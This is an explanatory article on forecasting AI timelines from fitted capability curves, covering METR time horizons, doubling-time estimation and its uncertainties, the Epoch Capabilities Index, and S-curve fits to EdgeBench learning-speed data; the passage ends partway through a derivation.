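# Forecasting AI timelines for clients from capability curves fitted to recent data

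## How a capability curve becomes a date

AI timeline forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. In one widely used method, a forecaster plots the test results of past AI models against their release dates, fits a curve to the points, and extends the curve until it reaches a level that matters to the client. The fitted curve is called a capability curve, and the date when it reaches that level is the forecast.

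The best-known example comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR extended that trend and expected that in under five years AI agents would independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

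The clients for such dates usually face a decision with a long lead time. A firm may be choosing whether to train staff for work that software could soon take over. Investors want to know whether a product will be able to do what its valuation assumes, and a public body may need a reporting rule in force before the systems it covers arrive. Most of them ask some version of "when will AI do this work?" Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe wanting to know "if and when AI will automate our jobs". Epoch's staff gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own office and concluded "not yet". A trial like that settles the "if" for today's models. The "when" takes a curve, and five steps:

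1. Choose a measure of AI ability.
2. Choose which models count.
3. Fit a curve to their results.
4. Extend the curve to a threshold, a level of the measure that matters to the client.
5. Translate the threshold into an event the client would recognise.

### Choosing a measure

The simplest measure is the percentage of one benchmark (a standard test for AI models) that a model gets right. This score is easy to read, but it has a floor and a ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that random guessing scores 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%. Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, meaning the best models nearly complete the test and it no longer separates them. A single test will therefore rarely give a forecaster a five-year trend.

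The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining tests, 41 of them in Epoch AI's description. The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. It then searches for the values that bring predicted scores closest to the observed ones, where

predicted score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. Because many models have results on several benchmarks, the overlaps show how hard each test is relative to the others, and an old model and a new one can share a scale without sharing a test.

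The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed it by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. The public index uses a rescaled version on which the leading models of autumn 2026 score in the 160s. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 166, so a two-point lead is too small to plan on. The single number also doesn't show differences by field. Lee gives Astra 170 on a maths version of the index, but 164 on software, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number", and publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark.

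The time horizon is measured in hours of human work, a unit that clients already know. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, runs the model on the tasks, fits a curve of success probability against human time, and finds the point where that curve crosses 50%. An 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A four-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, not the model's running time, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

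### Choosing the models

Developers release many models that are small, cheap or behind the frontier, and including them all would flatten the curve. The usual rule is to keep only frontier models, those that beat every earlier model's score when released. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) calls this rule "SOTA on release" (SOTA means state of the art) and compares it with three alternatives. One keeps the main numbered releases from three large developers. The other two convert the record into daily values, and one of these draws a straight line between successive record-holders, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress. Epoch's broad conclusions held under all four rules.

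METR has limited capacity and skips some releases, so it warns against treating its list as a complete account of the most capable models. An evaluation also typically takes at least one to two weeks. The last point on the chart can therefore lag behind the best model a client could already buy.

### Fitting the curve

The choice of curve depends partly on the measure. A percentage score cannot rise in a straight line for long. If models score 60% on a benchmark and gain 20 points a year, a straight line would put them at 120% in three years. Forecasters therefore fit an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off at a ceiling. A time horizon has no maximum, and METR fits an exponential curve to it, which means that the time it takes to double (the doubling time) is constant. METR rejects the S-curve here because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of an S-curve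 looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data could put the ceiling almost anywhere. The ECI has no maximum either, although it is calculated from bounded scores. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability on their scale had risen in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year.

Exponential growth is easiest to see on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same amount. The values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours are evenly spaced on this axis, while on an ordinary axis the gaps between them keep growing. A time horizon that doubles every four months therefore makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. This is called a log-linear trend, and its slope gives the doubling time.

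Equal steps on a logarithmic scale of human task time need not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line fitted to past results describes those results, but does not guarantee that the next doubling of the time horizon will take as long as the last.

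### From the curve to a date

Call the current level *H*, the target *T* and the doubling time *d*. If growth stays exponential, the level after *t* months is *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting this equal to *T* and solving for *t* gives the basic formula:

date = start date + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current level)

The term log₂ counts doublings: log₂ 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Suppose the frontier stands at 4 hours, the doubling time is four months, and the client cares about tasks that take a skilled person 32 hours, or four working days. The target is eight times the current level, so reaching it takes three doublings, or 12 months. A forecast that starts on 1 January gives a date of 1 January the following year. The doubling time in this example is realistic, but the starting level is already out of date. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list in May 2026, it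 also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The same arithmetic can also predict the level of capability on a given date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026. The best measured horizon was about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster, so the forecast had a higher median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40. By early March, METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

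If a measure rises in a straight line, the wait is the remaining distance divided by the slope. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a gain of 1.65 units at 0.55 a year takes three years. For an S-curve, the forecaster solves for the date when the curve reaches the target, but no such date exists if the target is above the fitted ceiling.

The current level deserves more care than it usually gets. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates the horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, with a 95% range of 170 to 729. With a 32-hour target and a four-month doubling time, the low end of that range gives a wait of 14 months and the high end less than six. Starting from the fitted line instead of the newest model's own score removes some of this noise, but not errors that affect every model alike. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible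 systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date by nearly five months at a four-month doubling time.

### Two kinds of interval

The range given with a forecast is often a confidence interval for an estimated quantity, such as the slope of the line, and it assumes that the chosen curve is the right one. Clients tend to read it as the range in which the future will fall, which is wider. METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. At those rates, three doublings would take 321 to 483 days, or roughly 11 to 16 months.

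A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, such as the score of the best model released next December. It is wider, because individual models scatter around the line even when the line is correct. For a straight line fitted by ordinary least squares to *n* points, with typical scatter *s*, the standard errors at a future time *t* are:

for the line: *s* × √(1/*n* + (*t* − *m*)²/*Q*)

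for one new observation: *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*t* − *m*)²/*Q*)

Here *m* is the average date of the data points, and *Q* is the sum of their squared distances from *m*. Both errors grow as the forecast moves away from the data. The extra 1 in the second formula accounts for the scatter of individual models, which more data does not reduce.

The range Ho and colleagues published for their own extrapolation leaves out several sources of uncertainty. They extended the ECI trend by three years, to October 2028, and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval for their slope runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, a difference that grows to 0.66 units over three years. Their conversion formula, horizon = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58), turns 0.66 units into a factor of about 11, which accounts for the entire published range. Scatter between models,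 error in the conversion and the chance that the trend bends would all widen it. Neither kind of interval, as usually calculated, allows for a bend in the trend.

### From a threshold to an event

The formula gives a date for reaching a time horizon, but the client asked about work. A 32-hour horizon means a model has even odds of completing a self-contained, well-specified task of that length. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, warns that people cannot necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's horizon, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

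The gap between performance on benchmarks and performance on real work can be large. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long when estimated from benchmarks as the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work. If that gap applied to the client's tasks and stayed constant, the forecast would have to allow for five more doublings of the horizon.

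The date depends most on four choices: the fitting window (the range of model release dates included in the fit), the curve, the threshold and the translation. The table shows the worked case with one choice changed at a time.

| Choice changed | New assumption | Doublings | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours to 32 hours, four-month doubling time | 3 | 12 months |
| Window | Data from 2019 to early 2025, seven-month doubling time | 3 | 21 months |
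| Curve | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 3 | 11 months |
| Threshold | One working month (167 hours) | 5.4 | 22 months |
| Translation | Naam's factor of 33 between benchmark and real work | 8 | 32 months |

Forecasters often revise several of these inputs together. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The reasons included a shorter doubling time (4 months, down from 5.5) and a lower threshold (an 80% horizon of one year, down from three). In the basic formula, the lower threshold alone removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, which take a little over six months at the new pace.

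## How a doubling time is estimated, and how exact it is

The date formula takes the doubling time as a single number, such as four months. METR estimates it in two steps, first fitting each model's passes and failures to get a time horizon, then fitting a line through the horizons of successive models. Some errors in this process shift every forecast date by the same number of months. Others grow with the distance to the target, so they matter most to clients with distant thresholds.

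### Stage one: a horizon for each model

METR sets out the first fit in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a review of its own choices. Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then assumes that the probability of a pass follows this curve:

*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%. The slope *β* controls how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

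The curve is easier to read as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are (*h* ÷ *t*)^*β*. A model with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, which is roughly the slope that METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, has odds of 4^0.6, or 2.3 to 1, on a one-hour task. Its chance of success falls gently as tasks get longer, from 70% on a one-hour task, a quarter of its horizon, to 30% on a 16-hour task.

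For each model, a computer searches for the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Many tasks are closely related, so METR groups them into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times.

### Stage two: a line through the horizons

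The second fit plots the horizons of frontier models against their release dates and draws a straight line through the logarithms:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *b* × release date

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, describes this step as an ordinary least-squares regression. The slope *b* is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1 ÷ *b*. METR's doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 corresponds to a slope of 0.0076.

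In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) argued that the exponential trend follows almost automatically once METR assumes a logistic curve. As evidence, shash42 recovered the trend from each model's overall accuracy, the spread of task lengths and a fixed slope of 0.7, without looking at which tasks the models had passed. A METR employee replied in the comments that many other curves, including a crude straight-line fit, give the same trend. Another commenter pointed out that the trend depends on when a new model solves one more task, which no curve of success against task length can determine. Fithian also notes that stage one does not use release dates, and treats the exponential growth as an empirical result.

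The replies are right about the trend, but shash42's exercise suggests that a horizon is little more than a model's overall pass rate converted into hours using the lengths of the tasks in the suite. The choice of tasks therefore matters a great deal.

### The interval around the estimate

METR measures the effect of that choice with a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It works on three levels:

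1. Draw task families at random from the existing ones, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each chosen task, draw attempts in the same way.

METR recomputes the weights, refits the curve and repeats the whole procedure many times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The interval for the doubling time comes from the same kind of resampling.

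Resampling attempts alone would make the estimates look far too exact, because a model that passes a task once usually passes it every time. Fithian found that 83% of model-task pairs ended in all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Adding new task families would narrow the interval, but running every task 50 times would hardly change it.

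Small numbers of tasks can produce odd results. In METR's original suite, shash42 counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range the frontier moved through in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity exercises.

The bootstrap does not capture every source of uncertainty, because it treats the human completion times as exact and the logistic curve as correct, and draws only from tasks METR already has.

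### The November 2026 figures and the new tasks

METR's latest estimate is that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, along with horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about sevenfold at January's doubling time of 131 days.

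The task suite changed between the two estimates. January's version had no task longer than 30 hours. The November update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The 27-hour figure applies to the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month trend may therefore not hold for clients whose work depends on judgement.

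The drop in doubling time from 131 to 110 days is weak evidence that AI progress has sped up, because the two figures come from different task suites and an earlier change of tasks moved the estimate by more. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two sets of models mostly overlapped. The new figure was only just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, even though that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks and the two suites had many in common. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

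### Level errors and slope errors

A level error is a mistake in how high the line sits, and a slope error is a mistake in how steeply it rises. They affect the date differently. Suppose that the measured horizon *H* is too high by a factor *k*, so that the true level is *H* ÷ *k*. With target *T* and doubling time *d*, the wait becomes:

*d* × log₂(*T* ÷ *H*) + *d* × log₂ *k*

The second term does not contain the target, so an error in the estimated horizon shifts every date by the same amount. If the estimated horizon is double the true one and the doubling time is 3.6 months, every date moves 3.6 months later, whether the client cares about day-long tasks or year-long ones. An error in the doubling time changes the wait in proportion to its length. If the true doubling time is 20% longer than the estimate, a 10-month wait grows by two months and a 30-month wait by six.

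The table starts from a level of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. For the level, it uses the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error in the human times. For the doubling time, it uses the same percentage uncertainty as the January estimate, on the assumption that this also holds for November. The January interval ran from 18% below the central figure to 23% above it.

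| Target | Doublings | Central wait | Range from level error | Range from slope error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 5.1 to 13.8 months | 7.7 to 11.6 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22.4 months | 18.0 to 26.7 months | 18.3 to 27.5 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34.3 months | 30.0 to 38.6 months | 28.0 to 42.2 months |

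For the nearest target, the level error produces a range more than twice as wide as the slope error does. The two ranges are about equal at one working year, and beyond that the slope error produces the wider one. A client planning for next year gains more from a better estimate of where AI stands now than from a third significant figure in the doubling time.

Many errors don't change the slope of the fitted line, which determines the doubling time. If every human completion time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and all the points move up by the same distance on a logarithmic axis. The slope changes only when an error affects old and new models differently. In January 2026, METR revised its horizon estimates down by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and up by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. Together, these revisions made the line steeper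 and shortened the doubling time.

### How much the modelling choices matter

METR's March 2026 review concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. That made it the most sensitive case, because few tasks were long enough to show at what length it stopped succeeding.

METR ranks the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks had to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, and the resulting intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private. Leaving out the public ones changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks at which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any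 of the public tasks, and METR regards the high scores as legitimate. At 3.6 months per doubling, a forecaster who left out the public tasks would still get a date almost three months later.

The shape of the success curve is another source of error. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A steep curve fits these failures badly, so the fitted curve is shallower and falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

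METR tried 11 alternatives to its standard fit, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35%, or 0.6 of a doubling (about two months of progress at the November pace), and raised the 80% horizon, in some cases doubling it. METR then checked how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, which suggests that there is too little data to fit a separate slope for each.

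Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit also mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes. This is a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to stop a fit from following noise too closely. The penalty made every curve too shallow, which tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so progress looked slightly faster than it was. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

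### Errors in the human times

The accuracy of the horizon depends on the completion times used to calculate it. For each task, METR usually takes the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times from people's successful attempts. Where it has no usable attempts, it relies on an expert's estimate. It does this for 29% of tasks overall, by Fithian's count, and for far more of the long ones. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more.

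These times are noisy. METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise does not simply cancel out, because the tasks listed as longest are likely to include many whose lengths were overestimated, and a model that passes them gets too much credit.

METR tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The other correction, SIMEX, adds more noise to the data, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. With the standard curve, it reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR treats this as a rough indication because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

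By the same method, noise made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. The correction therefore lowers the newest points but barely changes the older ones, so it also reduces the slope, though modestly. Horizons doubled 7.7 times between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. Cutting the Opus 4.6 figure by 36% removes 0.65 of a doubling, which would lengthen a doubling time calculated from those two models alone by about 9%. Correcting only the last model would usually matter less in a line fitted through a dozen.

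ErnestScribbler reached a similar result with a different method, treating METR's human task times as uncertain instead of exact and carrying that uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time. The analysis accounted for failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts, and tasks that no person completed. The intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time barely changed.

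Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Someone who gives up on a task would presumably have needed longer than the people who finished it, so leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. This correction goes in the opposite direction from those in METR's review, but there is no good reason to assume they cancel exactly. At the November pace, it would bring every date forward by one to two months.

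ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks. Correcting for this would raise the newest models' horizons most, so the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

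### A scale with a flat stretch

Even with perfect human times, the scale would be flawed, because tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledged that its two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and bottom of the success record separately. It suggested a spline, a flexible curve made of joined segments, but had earlier preferred a method that was easy to understand. METR later tried a separate spline for each model, but these did not perform better than its best logistic curve.

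Fithian replaced log *t* in the stage-one formula with a single spline, shared by all 26 AI systems, that can rise steeply or hardly at all but never falls. This produced the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. On task families left out of the fit, the spline models scored better on average than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 accuracy measures. Horizon estimates changed most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same estimates.

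The flat stretch therefore has little effect on the current level. It does complicate the history, because moving through the 2-to-30-minute range added almost four doublings to the chart for a fairly small gain in ability. METR's trend is still close to straight, and Fithian's results suggest this may be because the chart in effect tracks general ability on its tasks, with hours as approximate labels. The same model also gives each AI an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons do.

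This matters most when a forecast runs past the data. Fithian sees no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should keep the same relation between human time and difficulty. Even if the underlying pace of progress stayed the same, horizons could jump by several doublings within months if difficulty rises slowly with task length in that range, or stall if it rises quickly. Cotra gives one reason to expect a slow rise. Month-long projects usually break down into shorter pieces, so an agent that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on much larger ones. Cotra doubts that this will work fully, because dividing a project cleanly is itself a long task.

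### What saturation does to the interval

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time to estimate that length. A model that solves most of the suite's longest tasks fails too few to show where its success rate drops to 50%, so the upper end of the interval becomes almost arbitrary. Opus 4.6 is the clearest case, with an estimate of 12 hours and a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the suite longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

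The next table gives the width of several intervals in doublings, and the time that many doublings would take at 3.6 months each.

| Model and suite | Horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Time Horizon 1.1 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.7 | 6 months |
| GPT-5, Time Horizon 1.1 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.0 | 7 months |
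| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 3.5 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.1 | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Time Horizon 1.1 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 | 13 months |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show that adding longer tasks can narrow the interval. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the interval shrank by 1.4 doublings. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its interval was as wide as Opus 4.5's had been before METR added those tasks.

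Saturation mainly affects the level of the fitted line, but it can also affect its slope. Ordinary least squares gives every point the same weight, however uncertain its horizon. The newest model has the widest interval and sits at the end of the line, where a misplaced point tilts the line most. A forecaster can refit the line without that model and see how far the forecast date moves.

### EdgeBench: a doubling time for learning speed

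Other measures also have short doubling times. ByteDance Seed (2026) reports in *EdgeBench* that the speed at which AI agents improve while working on a task doubles about every three months. EdgeBench has 134 long tasks in fields such as software engineering, science and formal mathematics. Agents submit work, receive feedback and try again for at least 12 hours, and their average scores over a run follow a log-sigmoid curve.

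A newer model might score higher because it knew more at the start. To limit this effect, ByteDance chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts earned similar scores, averaging 6.87 on a scale of 0 to 100. It defined learning speed as the average number of points gained in two hours, and ran each model three times on each task. It then fitted a log-linear trend to the two best models at each release date, starting in September 2025. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on their best score so far, so their gains did not come only from submitting more often.

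GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex had 221 days earlier, in September 2025. Eight times is three doublings, so the endpoints give 221 ÷ 3, or 74 days per doubling. The fitted line gives about three months, or 91 days. The difference looks small until someone extends it over a year:

- At 74 days there are 4.95 doublings in a year, and learning speed rises about 31 times.
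- At three months there are four doublings, and it rises 16 times.

The endpoint calculation uses only two models, so an unusually slow first model or fast last one directly affects the result. The line uses all the leading models, including those in second place, and implies a rise of about 5.4 times over the same 221 days. It is the better basis for a forecast, although 18 tasks and less than a year of releases are limited evidence.

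Neither rate can last long, because the score stops at 100. An agent that starts at 6.87 points can gain at most 93.13. If *g* is the best current gain, the number of doublings left is log₂(93.13 ÷ *g*). ByteDance reports two-hour scores for all 134 tasks but not separately for the 18, so this estimate uses the full set. GPT-5.5 scored 36.8 after two hours, which would be a gain of about 30 points from the same start. That leaves log₂ 3.1, or 1.6 doublings. Even if the gain on the 18 tasks was half as large, 2.6 doublings would remain.

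At three months each, 1.6 doublings take about five months, so the trend, extended from GPT-5.5's release in April 2026, would have reached the maximum score in September, long before the 16-fold or 31-fold rise. In practice, growth would slow before then, since an agent would need a perfect score on every task within two hours to reach the maximum. To track learning speed for longer, a forecaster could measure how long an agent takes to reach a fixed score, because that time can keep halving when there are no more points to gain.

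## S-curves and log-sigmoid fits

An EdgeBench score cannot exceed 100, so an S-curve is the natural choice for fitting it. The curve gives a forecast date for a client's target only if its ceiling is above that target, and the ceiling is the parameter that recent data determine least well.

### The formula

*EdgeBench* describes an agent's progress during a run with a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped on a logarithmic time axis:

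*S*(*t*) = *S*max ÷ (1 + (*t*mid ÷ *t*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the number of hours the agent has worked, and *S*(*t*) is its best score so far, averaged over many tasks. The curve has three parameters:

- *S*max is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches but never quite reaches.
- *t*mid is the midpoint, the time at which the score is half the ceiling.
- *β* is the steepness. The higher it is, the narrower the range of times in which most of the gains come.

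The formula is easier to use after rearranging:

*S* ÷ (*S*max − *S*) = (*t* ÷ *t*mid)^*β*

The left side is the number of points gained divided by the number still to gain. When *β* is 1, doubling the working time doubles this ratio. With a ceiling of 60 and a midpoint of one hour, the agent has 30 points after one hour, 40 after two and 48 after four. When *β* is 0.5, the agent needs four times the working time to double the ratio.

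If *β* is 1 or less, the curve is S-shaped only when time is plotted on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis it has no slow start, and the agent gains most at the beginning and less in every hour after that.

### How well it fits

ByteDance ran five models on all 134 tasks, three times each, for 12 hours at a time. Including longer runs, the experiments totaled about 38,000 hours. *EdgeBench* reports an *R*² of at least 0.997 for each model's average score over the 12 hours. *R*² is the share of the variation in the scores that the curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. Runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks gave values of at least 0.993.

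These figures are for averages. On a single task, the score usually stays flat for a while and then jumps. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent submitted 224 attempts at reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal from detector data, and only 27 raised its best score by 0.1 percentage points or more. The fit gets steadily better as ByteDance averages over more tasks, so the curve is a poor guide to how an agent will do on one project.

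Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, measured how poorly a log-sigmoid fit predicts later scores from early ones. For 252 combinations of model and task from EdgeBench, they predicted the 12-hour score from the scores at two and four hours, using some information from other tasks of the same kind. The log-sigmoid's median error was 10.9%, and fewer than half of its predictions came within 10% of the actual score.

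Other S-curves do almost as well. ByteDance compared the log-sigmoid with three rivals from statistics, and with a straight line in the logarithm of time. The errors are in points on the 100-point scale:

| Curve | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 |
| Log-probit | 0.398 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 |

Curves that bend clearly fit the data best, but the four S-curves are within 0.014 points of each other. ByteDance accepts that it cannot choose between them on fit, and prefers the log-sigmoid because it has a plausible mechanism.

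But a good fit is weak evidence for a mechanism. Liu and colleagues also tried a "retry curve", which assumes that an agent improves only by making fresh, independent attempts. Its median error at 12 hours was 10.7%, about the same as the log-sigmoid's. Yet ByteDance has direct evidence against that assumption. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points in one continuous 12-hour run, but only 36.1 when it restarted every two hours and kept its best result.

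ByteDance also fitted the log-sigmoid to the first 6.5 hours of each model's average and used it to predict the remaining 5.5. The typical error was below one point for all five models. This out-of-sample forecast was easy, though, because scores rose little after the sixth hour. Opus 4.8 went from 48.1 points at six hours to 51.3 at twelve. A straight line in log time, drawn through only its four-hour and six-hour scores, predicts 49.8, 51.1 and 52.2 for hours 8, 10 and 12. The actual scores were 49.8, 50.9 and 51.3, so even this crude method has a typical error of about half a point.

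The forecast also spans less than one doubling time. Going from 12 hours to 72 would take 2.6 doublings, over which small differences between curves could grow much larger.

### Where the curve comes from

The derivation in *EdgeBench* treats a task as a network of small pieces, each worth part of the score. Solving one piece makes related pieces easier. For example, an agent can start debugging a program once it runs, and can use a proved lemma in the next proof.

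Let *x* be the share of the attainable score that the agent has earned, or *S* ÷ *S*max. Progress is slow early in a run because few solved pieces can help with the rest, and it slows again late in the run because few unsolved pieces are left. If solved and unsolved pieces are well mixed across the network, the rate of progress is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest when the agent has earned half the attainable score.

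The logarithm comes from a second assumption, about search. Suppose each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount an agent has to search by the same factor, and the agent searches at a constant speed. It then needs, say, one hour for the first step, two for the next and four for the one after. The difficulty it can reach grows with the logarithm of time, and together the two assumptions give:

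d*x* ÷ d(log *t*) = *β* *x*(1 − *x*)

To solve this, divide both sides by *x*(1 − *x*) and integrate:

log(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)) = *β* log *t* + constant

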